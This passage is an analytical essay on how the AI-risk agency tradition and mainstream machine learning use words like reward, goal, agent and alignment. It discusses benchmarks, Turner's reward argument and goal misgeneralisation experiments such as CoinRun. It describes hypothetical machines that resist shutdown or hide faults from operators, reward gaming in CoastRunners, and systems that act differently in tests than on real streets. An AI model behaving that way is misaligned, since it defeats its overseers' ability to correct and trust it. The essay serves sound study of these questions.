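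Suppose someone wants to filter spam by counting exclamation marks. Each function in the family has a threshold and classifies an email as spam if the email has at least that many exclamation marks. The loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer. On the ten training emails in the table, a threshold of 1 produces three mistakes, a threshold of 2 produces one, and every higher threshold produces at least two, so the procedure selects 2.

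| Emails | Exclamation marks in spam | Exclamation marks in genuine emails | Average loss with a threshold of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 2, 3, 5, 6, 9 | 0, 0, 1, 1, 3 | 0.1 |
| Test, same inbox | 1, 3, 4, 7, 8 | 0, 0, 0, 1, 2 | 0.2 |
| A teenager's inbox | 1, 3, 4, 7, 8 | 0, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.5 |

The training error is 0.1, and the error on ten new emails from the same inbox is 0.2. Some increase is normal, because the engineer chose the threshold because it worked well on the training emails. Hardt and Recht call the difference between the risk and the empirical risk the *generalisation gap*. A filter can have a small gap and still be useless. For example, a filter that lets every email through does about as well on new emails as on old ones, but it catches no spam.

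The test error is only an estimate of the risk. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025) gives three conditions for it to be a good one: nobody used the test examples to build the model, the examples are independent draws from a single source, and there are enough of them. With *n* test examples, there is at least a 95% chance that the test error is within √(ln 40 / (2*n*)) of the risk. This margin is 0.014 for 10,000 emails but 0.43 for the ten in the table, so that test establishes almost nothing about the risk.

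This guarantee is powerful because it holds for any *f*. The filter could count exclamation marks or be a neural network with a trillion parameters, and the engineer does not have to understand it. Omohundro and Yudkowsky also wanted conclusions that would hold whatever the machine was made of, but they assumed that the machine pursues a goal consistently, while a machine learning researcher assumes that new cases will come from the same source as existing ones.

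### When the source changes

The last row of the table shows the same filter in the inbox of a teenager whose friends use a lot of exclamation marks. It misclassifies five messages in ten, no better than chance, although the engineer trained and tested it correctly.

The guarantee holds because each test email has an expected loss equal to the risk, so the average loss over many test emails is likely to be close to it. An email from another source has a different expected loss, which cannot be estimated from emails in the first inbox, however many there are. If only 5% of future emails come from elsewhere, the error can rise by at most 5 percentage points. But the engineer would need to know the 5% figure to use this limit, and the test set does not contain it.

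Small changes in the data can also reduce accuracy. Researchers recreated the test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two widely used collections of labelled photographs, by following the original procedures. Every model they tried was less accurate on the new photographs. Hardt and Recht conclude that generalisation means success only on "more data from the same source". By the field's own theory, a good test score gives no assurance about how a system will behave in unfamiliar situations.

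### The reinforcement learning formalism

Reinforcement learning deals with decisions that affect later decisions. Its standard model is the *Markov decision process*, for which *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) cites the mathematician Richard Bellman's work of 1957. It has these parts:

- a set of states *s*, such as "battery low";
- a set of actions *a*, such as "return to the dock";
- transition probabilities P(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the chance of each next state *s*′ after an action;
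- a reward *r*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) for each step;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later rewards count for less.

The aim is to find the policy π with the highest expected discounted reward, which *A Micro-Objective Perspective of Reinforcement Learning* (2019) writes in essentially this form:

maximise over π: E[ Σ γᵗ *r*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) ]

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner always cleans when its battery is full, which earns a reward of 2 and leaves the battery low. When the battery is low, the robot can either return to its dock, which earns nothing and refills the battery, or keep cleaning, which earns another 2 but has a 50% chance of draining the battery for good. If the battery doesn't drain, it stays low and the robot faces the same choice again.

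With a discount factor of 0.9, if the robot always docks when its battery is low, a full battery is worth V = 2 + 0.9 × 0.9 × V, or about 10.5, and a low battery is worth 0.9 times that, or about 9.5. If it always keeps cleaning instead, a low battery is worth W = 2 + 0.9 × 0.5 × W, or about 3.6, so the best policy is to dock. With a discount factor of 0.3, a low battery is worth about 0.7 if the robot docks and about 2.4 if it keeps cleaning, so the best policy is to keep cleaning and risk draining the battery.

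Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, puts a version of this objective under the heading "Maximum expected utility principle", so the resemblance to the agency view is known in the field. But the formalism doesn't specify how the trained system chooses its actions. An engineer could store the vacuum cleaner's best policy as a two-line table, or install a program that simulates the battery, adds up future rewards and works out each time that docking is better. Both robots would earn the same expected reward. Murphy also treats an internal model of the world as optional.

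The two robots would behave differently if the engineer fitted a battery that never dies and updated the simulation to match. The robot that plans ahead would go on cleaning, while the robot with the table would keep returning to its dock. Omohundro's chess robot resists shutdown only if it can foresee shutdown and what would follow from it. Someone who knows only a system's reward function and score can't tell whether it foresees anything.

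### How benchmarks became the standard of progress

A *benchmark* is a shared task, with a fixed dataset and a score, that lets research groups compare their systems. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) is a sociological history of how benchmarks came to dominate AI research. Koch and Peterson interviewed 45 people from universities, companies and government, including the officials who introduced benchmarking. They also used archives, as well as 90,000 papers from 14 conferences between 1993 and 2018, from which they estimated how often researchers published on five approaches to AI.

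In their account, early AI researchers had plenty of money and no agreed way to settle arguments. From the 1960s, the US military research agency DARPA gave a few elite laboratories millions of dollars a year with few conditions. John McCarthy thought intelligence was logical reasoning, while Marvin Minsky thought it came from many simple parts interacting. McCarthy left to found his own laboratory. In the 1980s, DARPA's managers often lacked the expertise to judge the work. According to a history the agency commissioned, they relied partly on the speakers' "body language, perspiration, and nervousness". Late in that decade, commercial AI programs failed to deliver what their sellers had promised, and funding collapsed.

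Speech recognition had an especially bad reputation. In 1969 John Pierce, an executive at Bell Labs, had compared its appeal to funders with that of schemes for extracting gold from the sea. In 1985 Allen Sears, a DARPA manager with a small budget, proposed a competition. Researchers would build programs to transcribe speech, DARPA would test the programs on recordings not used in building them, and the program that transcribed the most words correctly would win the grant. Everyone would have to share their methods.

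Sears's colleague Charles Wayne ran the first contest in 1987, between a system of hand-written rules from Carnegie Mellon University and a statistical program from the company BBN. Linguists had dismissed statistical programs of this type as "dumb engineering". The statistical program won narrowly, to general surprise. It won again the following year, by a wide margin and against more competitors.

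The idea predates DARPA. Bill Highleyman, who worked on handwriting recognition, was mailing his data to other researchers around 1959. But DARPA made it a condition of funding, and other parts of the field soon copied it. By 1995, a speaker at an ICML workshop was complaining that shared datasets encouraged dull papers about tiny improvements. According to Koch and Peterson, a state-of-the-art score gradually replaced theoretical novelty as what a paper needed to be accepted at a major conference, though such a score was not always enough.

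Koch and Peterson also found that the field narrowed. AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet contest in 2012, closely resembled a design from 1989 but had 60 million parameters instead of about 10,000. Publications on deep learning rose sharply from 2013, while work on other approaches stayed flat. They partly blame benchmarks, because the safest way to get a record score was to slightly improve the current best system. They also point to cheaper computing power, larger datasets and the interests of big technology companies. The publication counts are good evidence that the field narrowed but weaker evidence of the cause, since many researchers may have switched because deep learning worked better. A later version of the study, *The Social Structure of Scientific Evaluation*, argues that benchmarks favoured deep learning, and that researchers came to rely on benchmarks because deep learning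 was so opaque that they found it hard to judge in any other way.

Benchmarks allowed AI researchers to make progress without agreeing on what intelligence was. When Yudkowsky founded his institute in 2000, he proposed to develop a general theory of intelligence. The field had by then spent more than a decade moving away from such theories.

### Claims about machines that do not exist

Koch and Peterson's history suggests why arguments about AI risk had no obvious place at machine learning conferences, although they did not study such arguments. Freiesleben and Zezulka's definition of a benchmark requires a prediction problem, data split into training and test sets, a measure of success and a public ranking. Omohundro's 2008 prediction that a powerful chess robot would resist shutdown had none of these. An author who submitted it would have had no such robot to run, no data about similar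 robots and no earlier score to beat.

A reviewer could not have repeated the experiment and would have had to assess an argument from economics and philosophy instead. Even if the reviewer had accepted the argument, other groups could not have built on the paper by improving its result by half a percentage point. The paper would probably have received few of the follow-up papers and citations that help a researcher get a job.

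Benchmark culture also discouraged ideas unrelated to superintelligence. Early machine learning papers often included a *learning curve*, which plots accuracy against the number of training examples and so shows which methods need little data. Tables of accuracy alone have largely replaced it. In a 2017 award speech at NeurIPS, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht compared deep learning to alchemy because researchers could make it work without understanding why. Yudkowsky had made much the same complaint in 2008. The deep learning pioneer Yann LeCun replied to Rahimi and Recht that abandoning methods that work because they lack a theory was like looking for lost car keys only under the street light.

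Researchers could also publish theorems. Alexander Turner and colleagues' result on instrumental convergence, stated in terms of Markov decision processes, appeared at NeurIPS in 2021. Conferences have also begun to accept position papers, which argue for a point of view. *Benchmarking Is Broken*, which NeurIPS accepted in 2025, attacks the field's testing practices. An argument like Bostrom's would therefore have been easier to submit in 2025 than in 2005.

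### The case for testing real systems

AI researchers have good historical reasons to distrust predictions about machines nobody has built. In 1958 the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt and the US Navy presented the perceptron, a simple neural network that sorted 400-pixel images into two classes. The *New York Times* reported that the Navy expected it to "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself and be conscious of its existence". The AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took about forty. In 1966 Minsky and his colleague Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a large part of a working visual system. The translation researcher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel called this kind of mistake the "fallacy of the first step", the assumption that success on a small problem means the large one is within reach.

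These failed promises were mostly mistakes about how soon machines would become capable. They are a reason to distrust timetables, and perhaps confident reasoning about future machines in general. Omohundro and Bostrom's central claims are about what a machine would do if it were capable enough. The failed promises do not refute those claims, especially now that neural networks can produce speech and text and interpret images.

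A better argument for precise claims is that they can turn out to be wrong. McCarthy and Minsky disagreed for decades and neither had to concede, but two rounds of DARPA's contest showed that statistical programs transcribed speech better than hand-written rules. No experiment could count against the claim that a "sufficiently intelligent" machine will resist shutdown unless its defenders say in advance how much intelligence is sufficient. If a machine allowed its operators to switch it off, a defender could always answer that it was not intelligent enough.

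Engineers also usually learn how to fix a technology by working on it. A safety method designed in 2008 for support vector machines, which were popular then, would have had few uses after researchers switched to neural networks. Nobody in 2008 could have tested a safety method on a large language model or known that such a method would be needed.

Researchers have also seen a sound theoretical worry in their own field prove exaggerated. Statisticians advise using a test set only once, because anyone who keeps adjusting a model in response to its test score may fit the model to the test. In an extreme case, someone could take a large number of programs that guess at random, keep those that happen to get more than half of the test answers right, and combine their answers by majority vote. The combined answers would score well on the test but be no better than guessing on new data.

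According to Hardt and Recht, if constants are ignored, the error in the scores of *k* models chosen in advance grows like √(ln *k* / *n*), where *n* is the number of test examples. If researchers choose each model after learning the scores of earlier ones, the error can grow like √(*k* / *n*). With 10,000 test examples and 10,000 models, the first formula gives an error of about 0.03. The second gives 1, which would make the scores meaningless. Researchers have tested tens of thousands of models on the most popular datasets.

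When researchers recreated the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 tests, the models that had done better on the old photographs generally did better on the new ones. Hardt, who calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", reports in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems) that the rankings held up even on a dataset that researchers had designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. One likely reason the rankings held up is that the models resembled one another and made similar mistakes. Another is that researchers tended to publish only clear improvements.

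A sceptic can apply this to AI risk and argue that a valid proof of what could happen in the worst case may be a poor guide to what will happen. The comparison is limited because researchers could check the ImageNet rankings afterwards by collecting some new photographs, and a misleading score did no lasting damage.

### What a test of present systems can miss

The usual reply is that some dangers may appear only in systems more capable than any researchers can test now. Freiesleben and Zezulka point out that a test score supports a wider conclusion only when combined with further assumptions. To conclude from tests of this year's model that next year's more capable model will be safe, a developer has to assume that the two are alike in the ways that matter, and the tests cannot establish that. So a developer who expects the next model to behave well is also making a claim about a system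 that does not exist yet.

Abilities sometimes appear without much warning. BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, could not easily learn to add numbers. RoBERTa could, with nearly the same design but about ten times as much training text. Testing only BERT would have given a poor idea of what the design could do.

The delivery robot from the shutdown problem shows how a new ability could make a harmless system dangerous. When the robot gave shutdown no value, it did best by hiding a fault. A weaker robot with the same utility function but no ability to hide faults would leave its operators alone and pass every shutdown test. If an upgrade then gave it that ability, it would start hiding faults, even though its goal had not changed.

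Benchmarks become less reliable as systems improve. Researchers need correct answers to mark a test, and Hardt warns that they are running out of ways to test models that know more than the people evaluating them. Other models can mark the answers, but they are biased in their own favour. When the model under test is at least as good as the one marking it, even the best statistical correction for this bias helps no more than doubling the number of answers checked by people. Benchmarks also face commercial pressure. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Culture* (2026) argues that many prominent benchmarks now do more for marketing than for measurement. The creators of these benchmarks claim to test knowledge or reasoning in general, but mostly test science and mathematics.

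None of this shows that a hidden danger exists. The reply can also become an excuse, because someone who always places the danger just beyond the best current system will never have to give up the claim. A defender can avoid this by naming the ability that would make a system dangerous. For the delivery robot, that is the ability to hide a fault. Engineers could start testing for concealment as soon as the robot acquires this ability, in a warehouse where a hidden fault would do no harm. But if the robot can tell the warehouse from a real street, the test has the same weakness as the spam filter's. The robot's behaviour in the warehouse and its behaviour on the street come from different sources, so a perfect score in the warehouse doesn't guarantee good behaviour on the street.

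## Words both sides use with different meanings

The two sides share many words because they took them from the same sources. Omohundro based his argument about rational machines on the theorem that von Neumann and Morgenstern proved in 1944. Reinforcement learning also draws on von Neumann's work. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) credits him and Bellman with starting the theory of sequential decisions on which the modern field is based.

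### The textbook agent and AIXI

Another common source is *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook that Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig first published in 1995. It presents AI as the study of agents. A rational agent, in the book's sense, chooses the action it expects to do best on a performance measure set by its designer, given what it has perceived and what it already knew. This definition applies equally to simple systems, such as a vacuum cleaner, and to a superintelligence.

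AIXI is a rational agent with unlimited computing power. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes an agent that acts in cycles, sending out an action each time and receiving an observation and a reward. AIXI doesn't know how its environment works, so it considers every computer program that could have produced what it has perceived so far. A program that is ℓ bits long gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), which favours simple explanations. The value of a policy *p* is then

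V(*p*) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) × R(*p*, *q*)

where R(*p*, *q*) is the total future reward that the policy would earn if program *q* were the true environment. AIXI follows the policy with the highest value. Suppose that only two programs fit, one of 10 bits and one of 13, so the first has eight times the weight of the second. Turning left earns 1 if the first program is correct and nothing otherwise, while turning right earns 5 if the second is correct and nothing otherwise. Measured in units of the smaller weight, left is worth 8 and right is worth 5, so AIXI turns left.

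No computer can run AIXI, because infinitely many programs always fit its observations. Hutter also described a restricted version that considers only programs up to length *l* and runs each for at most *t* steps. Its computing time grows in proportion to *t* × 2^*l*, and 2^*l* is about 10^30 for programs of 100 bits.

Both sides found AIXI useful, machine learning researchers as the theoretical limit of reinforcement learning and writers in the agency tradition as a precise model of an extremely capable mind with whatever goal someone gives it. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) points out that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible under a definition of intelligence that Hutter proposed with Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind.

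Hutter wrote that the agent's task is to maximise "its utility, defined as the sum of future rewards", so utility and reward are the same thing in AIXI by definition. Hutter's *Universal Sequential Decisions in Unknown Environments* states the theory in terms of minimising expected loss, which is equivalent because a loss is a reward with a minus sign. But AIXI is never trained. It calculates future reward directly every time it acts, which many trained systems do not do.

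### Reward and utility

The formula for expected utility and the objective of reinforcement learning look much alike:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ *r*ₜ ]

Both formulas average a number over possible futures. In the first, an agent compares actions by how much it prefers their outcomes. In the second, J scores a whole policy, and a training program changes the policy to raise that score. A delivery robot's utility function describes the choices it makes on the street today, while its reward is a number its makers supplied during training, perhaps months ago and in a simulator.

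Machine learning researchers often treat reward and utility as the same number. *Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a survey, uses von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to justify reward maximisation and refers to a "utility (or, reward) function". *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* describes reward as a stand-in for the "immediate worth" of a state of affairs. Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's standard textbook on reinforcement learning describes an agent as "always trying to increase the amount of reward it receives".

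Sutton also proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that any goal or purpose can be expressed as maximising the expected total of some reward. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly when this is true. A set of preferences must meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, plus a fifth about time. Adding the same first step to two possible histories must leave their order unchanged and multiply the difference between them by a fixed discount factor. If all five conditions hold, a reward function exists such that

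*u*(step, then history) = *r*(step) + γ(step) × *u*(history)

and if any of them fails, no such function exists.

The fifth condition rules out some ordinary wishes. Suppose a museum wants its robot guide to go up either of two staircases and come down the other. Whether the robot should come down the north staircase depends on which one it went up, so no reward calculated from the current step alone can express this preference. An engineer can solve this by including the staircase the robot went up in the description of the current state.

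Completeness is more controversial. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, object that some things, such as a walk on the beach and a breakfast, may have no common measure. Thornley attacked the same condition in the debate about money pumps, so the objection, like the theorem, now appears in both literatures.

Bowling and colleagues distinguish the case where an agent pursues its own preferences from the usual case, where a designer has the preferences and supplies rewards to a separate learning system. In the usual case, the theorem identifies which goals the designer can write down as a reward. It does not show which goals, if any, the trained system ends up with, or that the system wants reward.

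### Seven shared words

The same confusion arises with other words. The table gives the typical meanings, although plenty of people on each side use the other side's.

| Word | Agency view | Mainstream machine learning | Mistake if the two are confused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | A system that chooses actions for their expected results | Whatever supplies the actions in a reinforcement learning problem, even a fixed table | Expecting foresight from anything that engineers call an agent |
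| Goal | An outcome that the system pursues, by new means if necessary | The task that the designers set | Assuming that the system pursues the designers' task |
| Reward | What the agent seeks | A number used to adjust the policy in training | Assuming that every trained policy seeks reward |
| Optimiser | A system that steers the world towards some outcome | The algorithm that adjusts the parameters | Assuming that a powerful training algorithm must produce a powerful planner |
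| Intelligence | Skill at achieving goals of any kind | Performance on a range of tests | Treating a test score as a measure of power over the world |
| Safety | Preventing a catastrophe caused by advanced AI | Preventing any harm, including accidents and bias | Counting progress on one as progress on the other |
| Alignment | A match between an advanced AI's goals and human values | Training a model to follow instructions and norms | Taking polite answers as evidence of good final goals |

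"Agent" is the term machine learning has the least theory about. Abel and colleagues, two of them at Google DeepMind, pointed out that reinforcement learning has a standard mathematical model of an environment, the Markov decision process, but no standard model of an agent. Most papers treat the agent only as a means of solving the environment. Abel and colleagues want the field to look for general laws about agents. MIRI had the same ambition, but Abel and colleagues want to combine the theory with experiments.

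"Optimiser" can change its meaning within a single paper. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained their networks with Adam, a popular optimiser in the machine learning sense. They also discussed "mesa-optimisation", the possibility that a trained network will itself learn to run an optimisation process. Evolution has optimised both people and grass for reproduction, but only people make plans, so something produced by optimisation need not be an optimiser itself.

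The word "intelligence" can lead to errors in both directions. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tested agents on simplified versions of games they had already learned, and they often failed. This is good evidence that those agents generalise badly, but weak evidence about Bostrom's claims, because his claims concern systems that are good at achieving goals in many situations, and those agents were not.

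"Alignment" has changed the most. According to a 2021 doctoral thesis quoted in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one*, "AI alignment" had recently overtaken "AI safety" as the usual term for technical work on existential risk, partly because it was more specific. But *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, published at NeurIPS in 2022, used "align" for making self-driving cars, trading programs and recommendation systems do what their users intend. By 2025, the paper on simplified games described a video-game character's failure to pick up a coin as "misalignment".

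The older meaning survived alongside the new one. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), writing about the same coin-collecting game in *CoinRun*, defined alignment as getting AI to act in humanity's interests and suggested that it might be the most important task of the century. When a company reports that a model is better aligned, it may mean only that testers found the model's answers more helpful. Someone who learned the word from MIRI could easily take this as a claim about what the model would do if nobody were able to stop it.

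### McDermott's "wishful mnemonics"

Computer scientists worried about such words long before either side existed in its present form. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) complained that AI researchers gave parts of their programs names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL", which he called "wishful mnemonics". As Ireson-Paine summarises the point, such names describe what the programmer would like the program to do rather than what it does. A researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what the program was supposed to demonstrate.

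McDermott's remedy was to call the loop "G0034" and see whether anyone would still believe it understood something. He also admitted that "contexts" had been a silly name for a set of databases in Conniver, a programming language he had worked on. *wishful mnemonics* (2023) records that the AI researcher Melanie Mitchell later revived the phrase in an essay on why AI is harder than people think.

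Yudkowsky had also warned against suggestive names, in a post about other people's designs for AI. In 2024 Alexander Turner, who had earlier proved the theorem on instrumental convergence, applied the warning to Yudkowsky's own community. His list of suspect words included "optimiser", "inner goal" and "power-seeking" from the agency side, and "agent", "reward", "value function" and "hallucination" from machine learning. He also claimed that much of the case for expecting accidents with advanced AI consisted of word games.

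### Turner's argument about reward

"Reward" was the word that Turner had examined most closely. In 2022 he argued that reward is not, in general, what a trained system tries to get. He was writing mainly about policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly after each attempt. In the simplest of these, the change to a parameter θ is

Δθ = α × *R* × ∂ log π(*a*) / ∂θ

where α is a constant, *R* is the reward and π(*a*) is the probability of the action that the system took. Suppose a litter-collecting robot picks up a can with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) and otherwise drives past. With θ = 0, the probability is 50%. Say that the robot picks up the can and α is 1, in which case the last term equals 0.5. A reward of 1 raises θ to 0.5 and the probability to 62%. A reward of 2 raises θ to 1 and the probability to 73%.

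In this calculation, the reward sets the size of an adjustment. The robot doesn't have to detect or represent the reward. Turner therefore suggested thinking of reward as a "cognition-updater", a signal that strengthens whatever processing led up to it.

Turner then imagined a robot whose trainer presses a button whenever the robot puts rubbish in a bin. He thought the robot would be unlikely to seize the button once it learned what the button does, because training had strengthened thoughts about rubbish and bins rather than thoughts about buttons. A robot that cared about clean streets could also foresee that pressing the button all day would turn it into a robot that no longer cleaned them.

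Training selects for high reward, but Turner argued that it need not therefore produce systems that seek reward. Turner compared this to evolution, which selected for having many descendants, yet people mostly pursue food, friendship and other things that used to go along with having them. If the rewarded object is always the only red thing in the room, training selects for reaching red things just as strongly as for getting reward.

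Turner was attacking the belief that reinforcement learning produces reward-seekers by definition. He defined a reward-seeker strictly, as a system that reliably prefers getting the reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting the reward. He accepted that a system could seek reward, as AIXI does by construction, and that some people seem to value pleasure for its own sake.

### Replies to Turner

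Some systems do plan explicitly for reward. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess and Go, searches possible future moves and prefers those that lead to a win, which is what its reward measures. The pseudonymous writer Gwern observed that such programs give up territory in Go when they are ahead, because a safe win by one point gets the same reward as a win by fifty. Turner answered that AlphaZero's search depends mainly on a neural network's estimates of how good a position is, and that these may reflect features that correlated with winning in the past. Gwern thought this made little difference, since a longer search would correct the network's errors and bring the program closer to the real reward.

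Gwern also argued that simple training methods can produce reward-seekers. If only the left of a machine's two levers pays out, a network with no memory learns to pull that lever. If the payout then moves to the right lever, the network keeps pulling the left one until further training changes its parameters. A second network is given a record of its recent rewards and trained on many machines where the payout sometimes switches levers. After a switch, it loses a few times and then changes levers, although its parameters stay fixed. The same training method produced both networks, but only the second can respond to a change in reward without further training.

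Others defended Bostrom, noting that *Superintelligence* discusses learning methods that build up an evaluation function and use it to choose actions, and that the most famous results of the mid-2010s came from systems of roughly that type. One critic added that if an AI would be dangerous when training works perfectly, imperfect training is unlikely to make it safe. Turner's argument doesn't refute this, since a system that pursues something other than reward may still pursue something harmful.

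Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously. A language model is trained on text about reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins, so it may already have thoughts about reward that this later training could strengthen. Turner also distinguishes reward-seeking from most of what people call reward hacking in current models, where a system finds an unintended way to complete a task.

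The broader charge of word games met more resistance. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, agreed that the terms are suggestive but denied that the best arguments depend on them. Turner replied that the argument they were discussing relied heavily on the word "reward", and that without the word it is harder to justify singling out particular guesses about a system's long-term goals. Greenblatt said the argument would lose nothing if "reward" were replaced with a phrase for whatever led to reinforcement in training. Another reader recommended criticising bad arguments rather than vocabulary, because most people who use the word "expectation" for a weighted average do not think the average is expecting anything.

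Greenblatt's substitution is a fair test, and some arguments fail it. One that fails is "Reinforcement learning trains agents to maximise reward, so a clever agent will seize control of its reward", although it sounds almost like a tautology. After the substitution, the premise is that training strengthened whatever came before a high number, and the conclusion no longer follows. The argument also needs the premise that the system predicts the number and chooses actions to raise it, which is at least arguable for AlphaZero but false for the litter robot with one parameter.

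### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the far left of a level and must reach a coin while avoiding monsters and other hazards. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to measure how well agents handle levels they have not seen. The coin was always at the far right.

Langosco and colleagues (ICML 2022) trained an agent to play a video game on 100,000 generated levels for 200 million steps. Its only reward was 10 points for reaching a coin at the end of each level, and it became good at the game. When they then put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the hazards skilfully but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. They called this *goal misgeneralisation*, as opposed to a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck.

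In the racing game CoastRunners, the designers rewarded points instead of finishing the race. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that the agent circled in a lagoon hitting the same three targets, caught fire repeatedly, and scored about 20% more than human players. In CoinRun, by contrast, nobody had made a mistake with the reward. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) stresses that the agent received a reward if and only if it got the coin.

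Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment and tested the agent on 50,000 levels, where it got the coin 59.13% of the time. A policy that moved and jumped to the right at random got it 55.50% of the time, because the coin was often in the way. The researchers attributed the difference of 3.63 percentage points to the trained agent's skill at staying alive. In one level, they found the agent jumping up and down against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it.

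The coin had always been next to a wall, so the agent could have learned either "go to the wall" or "go right". Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable to find out which. The agent reached the wall 114 times, and each time it went through and kept going. The agent also had a second network, the *critic*, which estimated future reward during training. In 950 images from the game, the critic's estimate was much higher at the end of a level, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. In the wall experiment, its estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin used to be. The critic had therefore learned to value the wall in place of the coin, while the part of the agent that chose its actions had learned to go right.

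### Distribution shift and the wrong goal

A machine learning researcher can describe most of this without the word "goal". In training, "get the coin" and "get to the right-hand end" earned the same reward on every level, so the data didn't favor either rule. The test levels came from a different source. This is distribution shift, and it suggests more varied data as a remedy.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports a replication in which the coins were spread over the rightmost fifth of each level, and the agent could then find coins anywhere. Armstrong and colleagues used a different method, which compared pictures from new levels with pictures from training and proposed two possible rewards, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. A person then chose between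 them, which supplied one bit of information that the training data did not contain, and a retrained agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels.

We can predict from "distribution shift" alone that the agent may do worse on the new levels, but not how it will fail. A damaged policy might run into monsters or stand still, whereas this one crossed the level competently and ended up in the wrong place. The phrase "wrong goal" captures this difference, which matters for safety. In a strange building, a robot that keeps all its skills but heads for the wrong thing can do much more damage than one that malfunctions and bumps into a wall.

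Langosco and colleagues tried to make the word precise with a definition that compares two explanations of a system's path through an environment. In one, the system is heading for some goal. In the other, it is a "device" that reacts to each situation by a fixed rule. Goal misgeneralisation occurs when the reward is low but the goal explanation fits better. They tested this on scripted paths across a grid. The method gave a probability above 99.9% that a path to the wrong square came from a goal-seeker, and about 7% for a path that mostly wandered at random. The calculation quickly becomes impossible in environments as complex as CoinRun.

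Without such a test, people can apply the term to failures it doesn't fit. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) calls goal misgeneralisation a "well-researched out-of-distribution robustness failure" and gives the example of an agent that gets stuck when the goal or the surrounding lava moves. By Langosco and colleagues' definition, getting stuck is a failure of capability. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) is more careful, checking that agents that score poorly on the true reward still score well on the substitute.

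The best evidence that "goal" can be a useful description comes from Brown and Young (2026), *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. They trained 108 agents to find objects of particular shapes and colours in small mazes. Some agents had to find one object, and others had to find two in succession. They then tested each agent in mazes containing two objects, covering all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first. Training had not specified what to do with most of these pairs, so the agents' choices could have been haphazard.

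Brown and Young gave each object a score and modelled the probability that an agent prefers A to B as

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(score of A − score of B)))

If A scores 1 more than B, the agent should choose A over B 73% of the time. If B also scores 1 more than C, the agent should choose A over C 88% of the time. This pattern is a probabilistic version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's transitivity condition. Scores fitted to three quarters of the data correctly predicted the object chosen more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, compared with about half for guessing. For each agent, 24 scores therefore summarised 276 comparisons fairly well.

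The latest training had not rewarded these preferences. Agents trained on two objects in turn kept some attraction to features of the first, even when the second did not share them. Knowing the reward was not enough to predict whether an agent would favour shape or colour. Shape usually mattered more, but in one of Langosco and colleagues' mazes, an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

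In all these experiments, "goal" is a summary of behaviour. Langosco and colleagues said explicitly that they had not shown that their agent ran its own search or planning process. In their introduction, they nevertheless cite Omohundro and Bostrom and warn that a highly advanced system with the wrong goal might prevent its operators from shutting it down. Preventing a shutdown would take foresight, whereas the CoinRun agent could not find its way back to a coin a few steps behind it.

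## Competing explanations of the split

In 1995 a student could read about rational agents and neural networks in the same textbook, so the two vocabularies did not have to separate. Participants and outside observers have offered five main explanations for why they did: the date the agency view formed, the machines each side studied, the institutions each side built, the hostility of machine learning researchers, and the ideology of the people who worried about AI risk. Someone can accept several of these at once, but they predict different things, and some fit the early years much better than the later ones.

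### Timing

Yudkowsky and Omohundro had published their main arguments by 2008, four years before AlexNet. Neural networks could do so little then that anyone thinking about very capable AI had little reason to consider them, while decision theory already applied to agents of any ability. In 2008 a reader was already telling Yudkowsky that AI research had outgrown his picture of it.

Machine learning researchers remember the period similarly. In Data & Society's *The Craft of Science with AI* (2026), a researcher with about 25 years in the field says machine learning "actually started to work" around 2012 and recalls that, before the boom, nobody cared what machine learning researchers were working on.

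However, the vocabulary of machine learning was already well established by 2000, and Yudkowsky knowingly rejected neural networks because they were opaque. Timing explains why he seemed to give up little by doing so, since neural networks did not yet work very well. It also implies that the two vocabularies should have begun to merge once neural networks did work.

### Subject

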